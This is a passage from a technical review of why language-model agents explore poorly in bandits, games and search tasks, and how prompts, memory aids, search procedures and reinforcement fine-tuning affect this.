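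The researchers added one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move. This changed the model's preference nearly always when it had been less than 95% sure, and 62.5% of the time when it had been surer than that. A neutral sentence changed it only 9.6% of the time. The model had to answer immediately, with no chance to notice the mistake, so these figures probably overstate how easily a false claim would change its final action in normal use. They are still strong evidence that text can change which action the model takes.

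Editing activations was much less effective. Shifting the activations of up to 12 final reasoning tokens in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as shifting them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for those tokens at one layer with those from another decision produced the intended move 20.8% of the time.

This doesn't show that the activations were irrelevant. The researchers chose the location because a probe there could measure how settled the model's choice was, which is different from identifying the choice. They also left the model's earlier reasoning unaltered, so the model could still use it. Swapping the text was a much larger intervention because it changed everything the model could refer back to.

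In Wang's poker experiment, models departed from their own calculations more often than from their stated decisions. Together with the results above, this suggests that if the last written conclusion strongly influences the action, the error probably arises between the calculations and that conclusion. The model would then act on its conclusion even though its calculations support a different action. Gemma's choice of green fits this pattern.

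### A different goal can look the same

None of these experiments rules out that a model values something else. In the example with states X and Y, suppose the agent values success in Y at 3 instead of 1. The action for Y is then worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, more than the 0.7 for the other action, and the belief-action gap disappears. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or acted correctly on unusual values.

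Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's values from its choices, but it has to assume how the agent turns values into actions, so it doesn't solve this problem. Researchers would need other evidence about the values. For example, they could vary the size of the rewards and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A preference for the letter A should persist however large the rewards are, while a preference for immediate reward should weaken as the benefit of waiting grows.

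None of the studies applied these methods to the decisions in which Gemma passed over untried buttons. Researchers could start by editing its rationales, keeping the scores but changing which button is named as the highest-scoring. If Gemma then pressed the newly named button, its written conclusion would be driving the action. Researchers would still need to explain why its original conclusions didn't match its scores, which could be due to a reasoning error or a preference for buttons that have already given rewards.

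## Do prompts, memory aids and search procedures help?

Developers can make an agent explore better without knowing why its model explores badly, by having software do part of the work. Most of the fixes researchers have tried help in at least some tasks. But as the software does more, good results become weaker evidence of the model's own ability, and an agent that relies on a program written for one task may explore badly in another.

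The fixes below all leave the model's parameters unchanged. The first ones leave exploration to the model, and the last ones do most of it for the model.

| Fix | What the software does | What its designers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to explore | Nothing | That more exploration will help |
| Record or map | Tracks what the agent has seen and tried | How to interpret each observation |
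| List of untried options | Suggests what to try | Which options are likely to be good |
| Forced trials | Chooses some of the actions | Which actions exist |
| Parallel runs | Restarts the model and keeps the best result | How long a useful run has to be |
| Search algorithm | Controls how the agent explores | Depends on the algorithm |

### Telling the model to explore

Park and colleagues added one sentence of advice to GPT-4.1's prompt in their partly hidden grid. The model succeeded in 63% of runs without advice, 80% when advised to prioritise exploration, 72% when advised to balance exploration and exploitation, and 50% when advised to prioritise exploitation. These percentages are consistent with 54 runs per prompt, so the best advice would have added nine successes, a difference of borderline statistical significance. However, exploration error rose as success fell across the four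 prompts, from 0.099 with the advice to explore to 0.152 with the advice to exploit, which makes a real effect more likely than that comparison alone suggests.

The advice was unusually concrete in defining exploration as moving towards unvisited cells, which is nearly always right in a grid where revisiting a cell earns nothing. A vaguer hint about balancing exploration and exploitation had not helped GPT-4 in the bandit experiments.

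Similar advice did worse in text games. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) compared a prompt that encouraged exploration with a plain one on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The exploration prompt lowered all four models' scores in a set of science tasks and three models' scores in a set of cooking games, but it raised three models' scores in a simpler set of games.

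Wording also did little in the protein task. Karim and Keon found one change of wording that passed a preregistered test, but its effect almost disappeared when they repeated the test with new random seeds. Adding a sentence that gave the models a laboratory role reduced re-testing by at most ten percentage points, when the worst models were spending over 90% of their measurements on it. Instructions are easy to add, but their effects are so unreliable that advice that works in one task may not work in another.

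### Keeping the record for the model

*Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents* (2024) tested an early memory aid with GPT-4 on Android apps, where the model often repeated actions that had already failed. The researchers added counts to its prompt showing how often it had seen each screen and tried each action there. UCB uses these counts to calculate its bonus, but GPT-4 had to decide for itself what to do with them. In the camera app, where it had repeated itself most, its performance kept improving as the step limit rose. Without the counts, its exploration got worse.

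Park and colleagues' memory aid did more. After every move, a program updated a summary of the cells the agent had visited, the reachable cells it had not, the obstacles, and the subtasks it could now complete. All of this followed from what the model had already seen.

| Model | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Moves per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
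| GPT-4.1 with summary | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with summary | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |

With 27 runs per row, these gains of eight and ten successes are strong evidence that the summary helped. They don't show that forgetting was the models' only problem, because the summary also supplied some of the reasoning. It listed the reachable, unvisited cells, which are the places left to explore, and the subtasks ready to complete, so the model didn't have to check prerequisites. The model still had to choose a destination and find a route.

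Karim and Keon tested record-keeping and suggestions separately. For record-keeping, they gave the agent a list of the candidates it had measured, with the number of readings for each, their average and its uncertainty. For suggestions, they told the agent how the artificial set of candidates was built and that good candidates tend to have good neighbours. Neither aid changed the share of re-tests by more than five percentage points in the three models that re-tested too much, and half of the changes were increases.

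The third aid, unlike the other two, supplied new candidates. It listed ten untried ones, each one letter away from one of the agent's three best, and ranked them using a simple statistical model fitted to the agent's own readings. On the GB1 protein, the list raised the value of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and DeepSeek's final picks by more than three units, from about 1 on a scale with a maximum of 8.76. It made no detectable difference to the final picks of Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-6.1 Sol, which had already been trying plenty of candidates.

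The format of a record matters too. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents search a canvas for the strokes of a handwritten digit, seeing only part of it at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 71.7% of the canvas when it had a grid map and no earlier images, compared with 57.7% when it had all the earlier images and no map. It made 6.2 moves with the map and 3.5 with the images, so the map helped mainly by making it search for longer. Even with a map, GPT-5.6 Terra spent 46.1% of its moves on revisits at the harder level. Claude Fable 5, the most thorough searcher, found slightly more of the strokes with a written description than with a map.

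Records that a model has to write for itself are riskier. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (2026) had agents explore buildings and remember the objects in them, with either their full history or only their own notes. With only notes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each stopped exploring too early in 74% of runs, compared with 21% and 10%, respectively, with the full history. Sonnet had written down only 55% of the objects it saw, so poor notes may explain part of its problem. Gemini 4 Argon visited nearly every room in both conditions. Like Sonnet and Sol, GPT-6 Astra did worse when it could keep only its own notes, scoring lower on ARC-AGI-3.

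Even an accurate note may not change what the agent does. *OPINE-World* (2026) gives an example from an ARC-AGI-3 game. At step 928, the agent noted that it had ruled out one arrangement of the pieces because completing it had earned no reward. By step 972, it had built much the same arrangement again.

### Summaries that also give advice

JafariRaviz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on their hill, tree and clause tasks, replacing its history with a summary at regular intervals. Over 50 random instances of each task, four summaries per run raised its score from 0.23 to 0.36 on the hill task, from 0.66 to 0.81 on the tree task and from 0.42 to 0.57 on the clause task. The simple baselines still did better on all three.

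These summaries combined several fixes. On the hill task, the summary sorted the past queries by position and listed the unexplored gaps with their sizes. It also attributed those queries to a previous agent, and included a question about whether that agent had got stuck near a low hill and a request for a fresh plan. On the tree task, the summary listed every node the model could query next and included a warning against blindly continuing along the last path.

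The gains could therefore come from a shorter history, a list of untried options, direct advice, or the model not treating the earlier choices as its own. To separate these explanations, researchers could test the same list of gaps without the story about a previous agent, and the story without the list. JafariRaviz and colleagues tested the summaries only on this one small model, and designing them required knowing enough about each task to decide what counted as a gap.

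### Forcing the model to try things

Schmied and colleagues reduced Gemma2's regret by making it try every arm once, and they conclude that models act almost optimally once they have enough information. They also tested epsilon-greedy choice, summaries, self-correction and taking the most common of several answers. These methods had mixed effects on how many arms the models tried.

The forced trials made the problem much easier, so acting well after them is less impressive than it sounds. In the main version of the test, the arms' true means and the noise in the rewards both had a standard deviation of 1. With ten arms, the best has a mean of about 1.54 on average. An agent that tries each arm once and then sticks with the one that gave the highest reward gets a mean of about 1.09, compared with 0 for a random arm. One pull of each arm therefore closes about 70% of the gap between a random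 arm and the best one, even if the agent never explores again. The result doesn't show that Gemma2 would go back to a good arm whose first reward was low by chance.

The method requires only a list of actions, but it takes more steps as the list grows. Trying ten arms takes a fifth of a 50-step run, and no agent could try all 160,000 candidates in the protein task. Schmied and colleagues suggest that developers of agents with many tools may need to limit the choice of tools at first.

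Forced trials can also partly correct the opposite fault, too little re-testing. On Karim and Keon's artificial task, Gemini 3.1 Pro often named a candidate it had measured only once. When Karim and Keon replayed its runs from the logs and used the last four measurements to re-test its top three candidates, they recovered about 23% of what it had lost by naming the wrong candidate. The gain was small because the model usually ended with dozens of candidates measured only once, far more than four measurements could check.

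A separate exploration phase is a looser version of the same idea, since the harness sets when the model explores but not how. In *Look Before You Leap*, GPT-4.1 first explored each environment without a task, and Qwen3-4B then used GPT-4.1's findings. Qwen's success rate rose by 1.9 percentage points in household chores and 4.3 in crafting, but fell by 0.2 in science experiments. GPT-4.1 had reached only about half of the preset checkpoints, so setting aside time to explore doesn't help much if the model explores badly. Poor exploration sometimes made the later task harder.

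### Several short runs instead of one long one

JafariRaviz and colleagues also split a fixed budget of queries among two, three or four separate runs and kept the best result. An ideal searcher would gain nothing from this, because one long run could make all the same queries in sequence and find the same best value. This holds even in the tree, where a run can query only the neighbours of nodes it has seen, because all the runs start from the same root. The long run can also learn from its earlier results, while separate runs may query the same points.

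Models can still gain if their chance of success grows more slowly than their budget. Suppose that chance is

$$q(x) = 0.2\sqrt{x},$$

where x is the share of the full budget. One full run succeeds with probability 0.20. A run with half the budget succeeds with probability 0.2 × √0.5, or about 0.14, so two of them both fail with probability 0.86² ≈ 0.74. At least one therefore succeeds with probability 0.26. The second half of a long run adds little, while a fresh start gives the model another chance to begin well.

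Under this square-root rule, two half-length runs beat one full run whenever the full run succeeds less than about 83% of the time. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove more generally that when success grows as the budget raised to any power between 0 and 1, splitting helps only below a threshold budget. They state in the theorem that this threshold lies within the available budget, but this is a slip, because their formula puts it at about 17 times the budget in this example.

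The tree task shows what the extra runs add. For comparison, suppose an agent picks one of the six branches at random and follows it until it reaches the end or runs out of queries. With 48 queries in total, its expected scores follow from the values in the tree:

| Number of runs | Random branch | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
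| 3 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

When the queries were split into several runs, the models improved about as much as an agent that never compares branches. Splitting gave them more chances to start on a good branch, but it probably didn't make them explore better within a run. The benefit is limited because the best value is 12 nodes from the root. With four runs, each has 12 queries and can just reach it, but with five, each has only nine or ten and can't.

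Splitting the queries across several runs lowered some scores in JafariRaviz and colleagues' figures, although they write that it improved every model on every task. On the clause task, GPT-5 scored 0.78 with one run and 0.76 with four. On another instance, with 36 queries, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.51, probably because nine queries per run left too few to build on a good setting after finding it. Splitting is therefore most useful for models that would otherwise waste the rest of a long run.

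It needs no extra queries, but it works only when the task can restart and the score depends on the best result. In an ordinary bandit, every reward counts toward the score, so each new run would again lose reward to early exploration.

### Choosing among the model's own suggestions

Gurjar and colleagues' method, DORA Explorer, adds randomness to the choice between whole actions instead of between tokens. At each step, the model decides whether to explore. If it does, it lists 20 possible actions, and the software removes any it has already tried in the same situation. Each remaining action a gets a score

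$$s(a) = 0.8\,m(a) - 0.2\,v(a),$$

where m is the average log-probability the model gives to the action's tokens and v is how much that log-probability varies between tokens. The software rescales both to run from 0 to 1 across the list. Actions that the model finds plausible throughout score highest. The software then picks an action with probability proportional to e^(λs). At λ = 0, every action on the list is equally likely. At λ = 5, an action scoring 0.8 is about seven times as likely as one scoring 0.4.

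The bandit test used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the five-armed problem that Krishnamurthy and colleagues had used, extended to 500 rounds. A preset schedule raised λ from 0 to 40, so the designers decided when to explore.

| Agent | Regret | Runs with a suffix failure | Rounds on the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 1% | 82% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% | 74% |
| Greedy | 48.5 | 47% | 52% |
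| Llama, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% | 10% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% | 68% |
| Llama with DORA | 28.7 | 0% | 70% |

The figures imply that Llama, at temperature 0, chose the best arm in every round of two runs and never in the other 18. DORA did far better, but raising the temperature to 1.5 gave most of the same benefit, because random choices soon reach every arm when there are only five. In the cooking games, the same temperature reduced Llama's score to zero, because a valid action takes several words and random tokens often spoil it. DORA raised the score in these games from about 41% with a plain prompt to 50%.

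It also gave the best or joint-best score in most of the other comparisons between prompts, but it did not do so for any of the four models in the hardest set, long text adventures written by people. In the household tasks, two of the three smaller models each went from no successes to one in 36 runs, and the third only matched its best score with another prompt.

In the cooking games, Llama repeated an action in the same situation 185 times with DORA and more than 600 times with every other prompt. Much of that drop is automatic, because the software removes repeated actions whenever the model explores. A more informative comparison is random choice from the same lists, which did much worse than DORA and also worse than using no list. The model's judgment of which actions were plausible therefore helped, even though it had been stuck repeating itself.

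DORA needs no training or knowledge of a particular game. It uses about twice as many tokens as the exploration prompt, and it needs the probability of each token, which most closed models don't provide.

An older method, entropic activation steering, changes the model's internal state instead. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) added a precomputed vector to the model's activations to make it less certain of its next action, and reported more varied and exploratory choices. The method requires access to the activations, and making the model less certain in general doesn't by itself identify which option is worth testing.

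### Running a search algorithm with a language model

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning extends Thompson sampling to tasks in which a useful discovery may lie many steps away. The agent keeps a probability distribution over how its environment might work. At the start of each episode, it draws one possibility from the distribution and acts as if it were true until the episode ends, then updates the distribution based on what it observed. If the possibility it draws has a reward at the end of a long corridor, the agent walks the whole way and learns whether the reward is there.

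*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) divides this algorithm among three language-model roles. The first writes a specific guess about the environment, such as a possible target word in the word game Wordle, based on a text that describes what the agent knows and how uncertain it is. The second chooses actions that would be best if the guess were true. The third revises the text after the episode.

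The software makes the agent explore by testing one guess at a time, but the models do all the reasoning, so the result depends heavily on the model. In an environment where actions have partly random effects, regret grew linearly when GPT-4o filled the roles, but with o1-mini, an early reasoning model, it was about as low as with the standard version of the algorithm. Performance was worse in larger environments of this kind because the models planned poorly when outcomes were random.

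The designers also have to write the first description of what the agent knows. Arumugam and Griffiths note that describing the unknown effects of actions as a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities, naturally leads the model to keep counts of what happened. The description therefore gives the model a considerable hint about how to learn. When asked for a plausible guess, the model also may not produce each possibility as often as its stated uncertainty implies. If it keeps producing the likeliest possibility, the agent will stop exploring, as a greedy agent would.

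*APEX* (2026) leaves less of the choice to the model. Its software keeps a map of a game's milestones and their dependencies, and uses Thompson sampling to choose what to pursue. The map grows as the agent gains experience, so the designers don't have to list every strategy in advance. Removing the dependencies lowered scores in all three games tested, because the agent could no longer tell which milestones it could reach.

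*OPINE-World* instead directs the agent towards interactions that its model of the game covers poorly. This can break the habit of rearranging familiar pieces, but in some games it brought no clear benefit or used up actions without finding what the agent needed to progress. Exploring poorly understood interactions doesn't ensure that the agent learns anything useful, because they may be irrelevant to the goal.

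## Does reinforcement fine-tuning close the gaps?

Training changes the model's parameters, unlike prompts and search procedures, so the model might learn to explore without relying on software for part of the work. Reinforcement fine-tuning makes small models explore more and get more reward in tasks similar to their training tasks. The evidence that it closes the knowing-doing gap is much weaker, and a model trained for reward can also learn to stop trying options too soon.

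### How the training works

Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2 on the rewards from their own actions. At each step, the model wrote up to 256 tokens of reasoning and an action, then received a reward. It lost 5 points for an answer without a valid action, so it soon learned to follow the format. Each batch of experience came from 16 bandits of 50 steps, drawn from a pool of 512, and the tests used bandits from outside that pool.

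The training software then gives each response an advantage, A. This is the total reward from that step to the end of the run, minus a baseline for what the model could expect. Pressing an unfamiliar button can therefore earn credit for good rewards that come later, even if its own reward was poor. The update adjusts the model's parameters to increase the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big) - 0.05\,D.$$

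Here ρ is the response's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The clip function replaces ratios below 0.8 with 0.8 and ratios above 1.2 with 1.2. If a successful response had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 doesn't improve the objective any further, so one lucky run can't change the model very much. D measures how far the model has drifted from the original. Penalizing drift helps the model keep its general abilities, though it may also preserve some of its old habits.

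### More exploration, but still too little

Over 30,000 updates, fine-tuning raised the 2B model's coverage, the share of arms it tried, from 40% to 52% in ten-armed bandits, which still left nearly half of the arms untried. In 20-armed bandits, coverage rose by 13 percentage points. Coverage fell over the first 10,000 updates before it rose, so an experiment that stopped there would have suggested that training makes exploration worse.

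Training also weakened the tendency to copy the most frequent action in the record. When the record repeated one action up to ten times, the share of choices that copied it fell from 70% to 35%. The share that went to actions that were neither the most frequent nor the best-rewarded rose from 8% to 35%. Some of those actions were untried, but others had already done badly, so only part of the change is useful exploration. Copying remained strong after many repetitions. Over the full range of up to 100 repetitions, it fell from 96% to 67%.

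Schmied and colleagues increased exploration by adding 1 to the reward whenever the model tried an arm for the first time in a run. Coverage reached 70%, compared with 50% under ordinary training, and regret fell. The bonus was large, since the arms' true means had a standard deviation of 1. It rewards only first tries, so it doesn't teach the model to go back to an arm whose first reward was unluckily low. In a task with thousands of options, it would also reward trying useless ones.

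The effect on regret is less clear for the larger model. Schmied and colleagues report in the main text that training lowered regret for both sizes, but they acknowledge in the appendix that the untrained 9B model beat the trained one in the main comparison. They suggest that the extra exploration had not yet reduced regret within 50 steps. That may be right, but the 9B result is still weak evidence that training improved decisions.

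The gains depended on reasoning. When the 2B model trained without a chain of thought, it barely matched the untrained model with one. Raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought the 2B model level with the trained 9B model, but used up to 25,000 tokens per run.

The 2B model also learned tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Its average return against a random player rose from 0.15 to 0.75. (The 0.15 is the share of wins minus the share of losses, not the share of games won, as Schmied and colleagues describe it.) Against a strong search program, its average return rose from −0.95, which means losing almost every game, to 0. The prompt listed the legal moves, and without that list the return against the random player was only 0.45. Training can therefore improve play a great deal, but these results are weak evidence about exploration because the whole board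 is visible.

### Is there less of a gap between reasoning and action?

Schmied and colleagues state in their abstract that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but neither the main text nor the appendix includes a measurement of the gap after training. They measured it only in the untrained 27B model. Their main training results are for the 2B and 9B models, which were too poor at computing UCB scores for the same test to be used.

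There is some indirect evidence that reinforcement fine-tuning helps close the knowing-doing gap. Nearly all of the 27B model's gap came from not pressing untried buttons, and training made the 2B model press more of them. But the 2B model wasn't computing UCB scores during this training, so this change doesn't show that its actions follow its reasoning more closely.

*PaperGuide* does measure its model after training, using the three-armed UCB test. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then following it. It was first fine-tuned on examples from a larger model, then trained by reinforcement learning with separate scores for the plan and the answer.

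| Share of decisions | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| Correct reasoning and correct action | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Correct reasoning and wrong action | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Correct action, given correct reasoning | 41.6% | 50.3% |

When the trained model reasoned correctly, it acted on that reasoning more often than the untrained model did, but the share of all decisions in which it reasoned correctly and then acted wrongly stayed the same. The improvement is uncertain because the decisions come from only 64 runs, and consecutive choices in a run tend to be similar. Correct reasoning was still so rare that the test provides little evidence about models that usually reason correctly. The test compares the finished model with the untrained one, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the earlier fine-tuning.

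On the papers themselves, the trained agents needed 31% fewer tool calls than agents fine-tuned on ordinary examples, got slightly more answers right, and ran out of turns less often. This suggests that they spent less time repeating useless searches, which is one form of the gap in that task.

### Copying a good explorer

If a good algorithm already exists, a model can learn from the algorithm's choices instead of discovering them through reward. Schmied and colleagues' models came close to UCB's regret after supervised fine-tuning on 32,000 UCB runs. *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this training with giving the model hints from the algorithm while it plays. The hints include each arm's average reward and UCB bonus, so the model only has to add the two numbers for each arm and choose the highest total.

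The scores below are win rates on BanditBench, a set of 16 ordinary bandit tests and two contextual ones in which the model recommends films to different users. A model wins a comparison if it earns significantly more reward than another model or method over 30 runs, and ties don't count as wins.

| Agent | Bandits | Contextual bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full record | 27.7% | 0.0% |
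| Gemini 1.5 Flash, hints | 32.2% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, fine-tuned on UCB | 65.6% | 28.6% |
| UCB (a linear version for contextual bandits) | 90.6% | 96.4% |

The hints had little effect on ordinary bandits, even though Flash only had to add the numbers correctly and choose the highest total to match UCB. After 1,000 rounds, Flash had chosen the best arm 16.8% of the time with the hints, compared with 65.0% for UCB. This resembles Gemma2's failure to act on scores it had computed itself, except that here software supplied nearly the whole calculation. The hints made two small Gemma models slightly worse.

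Fine-tuning worked much better on ordinary bandits, and it raised Flash's score above that of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose best score without examples or training was 60.0%. On contextual bandits, Flash reached its highest score, 89.3%, when it had the hints both in its training examples and during the test. Both the model and the program contributed to that score, since the program still had to estimate each film's value for every new user.

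Showing the algorithm's choices in the prompt was less reliable. Five example runs raised Flash's best score on ordinary bandits to 50.2% but lowered Pro's to 56.4%.

### Higher rewards, greedier choices

An agent can earn more without becoming a better explorer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on five-armed bandits of 50 rounds and tested it for 300. One version imitated worked UCB calculations. The other versions used reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

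- the reward the arm actually paid
- a score based on the arm's true mean, from 0 for the worst arm to 1 for the best
- 1 for choosing the same arm as UCB, and 0 otherwise.

The second reward removes luck from the training signal. With 40 rounds left, the noise in the payouts alone has a standard deviation of about 6, which can easily hide the benefit of one exploratory choice. But only a simulation can supply this reward, because computing it requires knowing the answer.

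These are the results over 64 runs. The last column counts runs in which the agent never chose the best arm from round 150 onwards.

| Agent | Reward per round, first 50 | Reward per round, all 300 | Best arm | Greedy choices | Stuck runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0 |
| Imitating UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 4 |
| Trained on actual reward | 0.81 | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 3 |
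| Trained on true means | 0.84 | 1.01 | 81% | 96% | 4 |
| Trained to match UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 6 |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 3 |
| Greedy algorithm | 0.91 | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 16 |

Every trained version earned more than the untrained model and chose greedily more often. Some of the increase in greedy choices was an improvement, because the untrained model spent too many rounds on arms that looked worse, the opposite of Gemma2's fault. UCB chose greedily in 95% of rounds, and most of the trained versions came close to that rate.

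The stuck runs are a better sign of trouble, though there are few of them. The model trained to match UCB got stuck in six runs, compared with none for the untrained model and three for UCB. The increase over the untrained model is probably real, but the difference from UCB could easily be chance.

In the table, the greedy algorithm earned the same average reward per round as UCB over the first 50 rounds, even though in a quarter of its runs it never returned to the best arm. Training on 50-round totals therefore does almost nothing to favour UCB's behaviour over greedy behaviour.

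Suppose an arm with a poor record has a 5% chance of being 0.5 better than the current favourite and is otherwise 0.5 worse, and ten more pulls would show which is true. Those pulls lower expected reward by 4.5 (10 × 0.45). The information they provide raises expected reward by 0.025 (0.05 × 0.5) in each later round, so the agent needs 180 more rounds to make up the loss. It makes sense to drop the arm if the agent expects 50 rounds, but to keep testing it if the agent expects 1,000.

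Rewarding the model for matching UCB didn't solve this. UCB makes the greedy choice in 83% of the first 50 rounds, so a model can collect most of this reward without learning when to explore. The trained model settled on a formula of its own, which appeared in 98% of its reasoning:

$$\text{score} = \text{average reward} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n+1)}{n}}$$

This bonus depends only on n, the number of times the arm has been pulled, so unlike UCB's bonus, it doesn't grow while the agent pulls other arms. With C = 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues used for UCB, an arm tried once has a UCB bonus of 0.99 at round 50 and 1.19 at round 300. Under the learned formula, the bonus stays at 0.42. If the arm's only reward was 0, the model won't choose it again while another arm's average stays above 0.42. The model also made arithmetic mistakes, and when it departed from the formula, it made the greedy choice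 more than 86% of the time.

Early in training, the same model wrote the correct UCB formula, but it later used reasoning that suits greedy behaviour. A test that checked only whether a model's actions follow its own scores could count this change as a smaller knowing-doing gap, even though what the model "knows" has got worse.

At 300 rounds, the greedier versions still earned at least as much as the greedy algorithm and about as much as UCB, so their weakness had not yet reduced their average reward much. Over a long enough run, though, UCB should do better than a model that follows the learned formula, because UCB eventually returns to neglected arms. Chen and colleagues did not test how long that would take.

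Imitation had a different problem with length. The imitating model's calculation errors jumped at round 51, the first round beyond its training examples.

### Giving a failed attempt credit for what it taught

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each attempt at a task separately, so an attempt that fails but reveals where everything is earns nothing. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed this with a method called LaMer. It's a form of meta-reinforcement learning, which means training a model to learn quickly in new tasks. The model gets up to three attempts at the same task and writes a reflection after each failure, which it can read in the next attempt. An action's credit is

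$$G = g + \sum_{k} \gamma^{k} g_k,$$

where g is the reward from that action to the end of the current attempt, g_k is the reward from the k-th attempt after it, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model has three attempts to succeed once, and a success is worth 1. It can either guess, with a 40% chance of success on every attempt, or spend the first attempt exploring and then succeed for certain on the second. Ordinary training credits the first attempt only with its own result, so it values guessing at 0.4 and exploring at 0, and teaches the model to guess. Suppose training instead also credits the first attempt with a later success, multiplied by γ for each extra attempt needed. With γ = 0.6, guessing is worth 0.596 and exploring 0.6, almost a tie. With γ = 0.9, the values are 0.73 and 0.9. A model that explores first will do worse on its first attempt but better by its third.

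Jiang and colleagues found that pattern in two of three tasks when they trained Qwen3-4B. They compared LaMer with GiGPO, the best of the ordinary reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

| Task | GiGPO, one attempt | LaMer, one attempt | GiGPO, three attempts | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
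| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

The Minesweeper result is the most convincing evidence of exploration, because the game hides information that a failed attempt can reveal. The method also worked best there with a high discount factor, 0.9, as expected if early exploration matters. Sokoban, a box-pushing game, hides no information, so the gain there must come from learning from mistakes.

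The LaMer model also tried a wider variety of action sequences than the ordinary trained models. The untrained model's attempts varied even more but rarely succeeded, so variety alone isn't evidence of good exploration. LaMer took about twice as long to train because each attempt has to wait for the one before it, and it only helps when the model can retry the same task.

### What transfers to unfamiliar tasks?

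The evidence for transfer is fairly good when the new task is a larger or slightly different version of the old one. After Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Flash on easy five-armed bandits, its win rate on hard 20-armed ones was 48.4%, compared with 34.0% for Flash with a summary but without fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues' model still outperformed an ordinarily trained one when they added boxes to Sokoban and mines to Minesweeper.

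The models had more trouble when the rewards changed. Chen and colleagues trained them on bandits that paid 0 or 1 and tested them on bandits with continuous rewards, some of them negative. The imitating model had never seen a negative reward, and it often miscalculated its scores and then ignored them. It failed at both knowing and doing, even though it had learned only from correct examples. The model trained to match UCB through reinforcement learning performed much better. Those trained on the bandit's own rewards were less consistent, so the transfer advantage comes from combining reinforcement learning with UCB as the target, not from reinforcement learning in general.

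*Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) separated getting close to a solution from finishing the task. It compared two released 7B models on household tasks in ALFWorld, one trained on demonstrations and the other by reinforcement learning, in rooms that neither had trained in. One model acted until it was exactly two correct actions from success, and both models then continued from identical copies of that point.

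The reinforcement-learning model reached such a point in 82.5% of runs, and the imitating model in 13.3%. From the same starting points, the reinforcement-learning model finished the task 95.7% of the time, and the imitating model 56.5%. When the imitating model failed to reach such a point, it was almost always stuck repeating actions that changed nothing. More time wouldn't have helped it much, since the reinforcement-learning model got further in eight actions than the imitating model did in 48.

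To get near a solution, the agent clearly has to escape loops, but exploration isn't enough because it also has to pick up the right object and perhaps heat or clean it. Imitation probably works better in bandits because UCB's rule gives an action for every possible record of past choices and rewards, whereas an agent that strays from a household demonstration has no example to follow.

Both models were tested in new rooms, but on kinds of task they had seen in training. Jiang and colleagues also trained models on four kinds of household task and tested them on two others. Ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in 58.1% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 36.0% of those that involved moving two objects, while LaMer succeeded in 81.0% and 50.2%. These tasks still closely resembled the training tasks, which included heating an object and moving a single one.

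*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the widest transfer. Its method, PAPRIKA, has Llama 3.1 8B attempt many tasks in ten groups, including Twenty Questions, Wordle, Battleship and a murder mystery. It then trains the model to prefer its quickest successes to its slower or failed attempts. Like reinforcement fine-tuning, PAPRIKA learns from the model's own results, but it uses stored attempts instead of continuous trial and error.

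After training only on the other task groups, the model's success rate at finding the best arm of a bandit rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. This is the best evidence that a model can learn something general about gathering information, but the test was easier than an ordinary bandit in one respect, because the model was scored only on the arm it named after 20 pulls, so exploring did not lower its score. Answers in the wrong format also counted as failures, so part of the gain may come from following instructions better.

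Tajwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other groups of tasks left out of training. Success rose in every left-out group they report, though only minimally in Mastermind, and they warn that training may not help on some tasks and may even hurt performance. The full training didn't noticeably lower the model's scores on general benchmarks.

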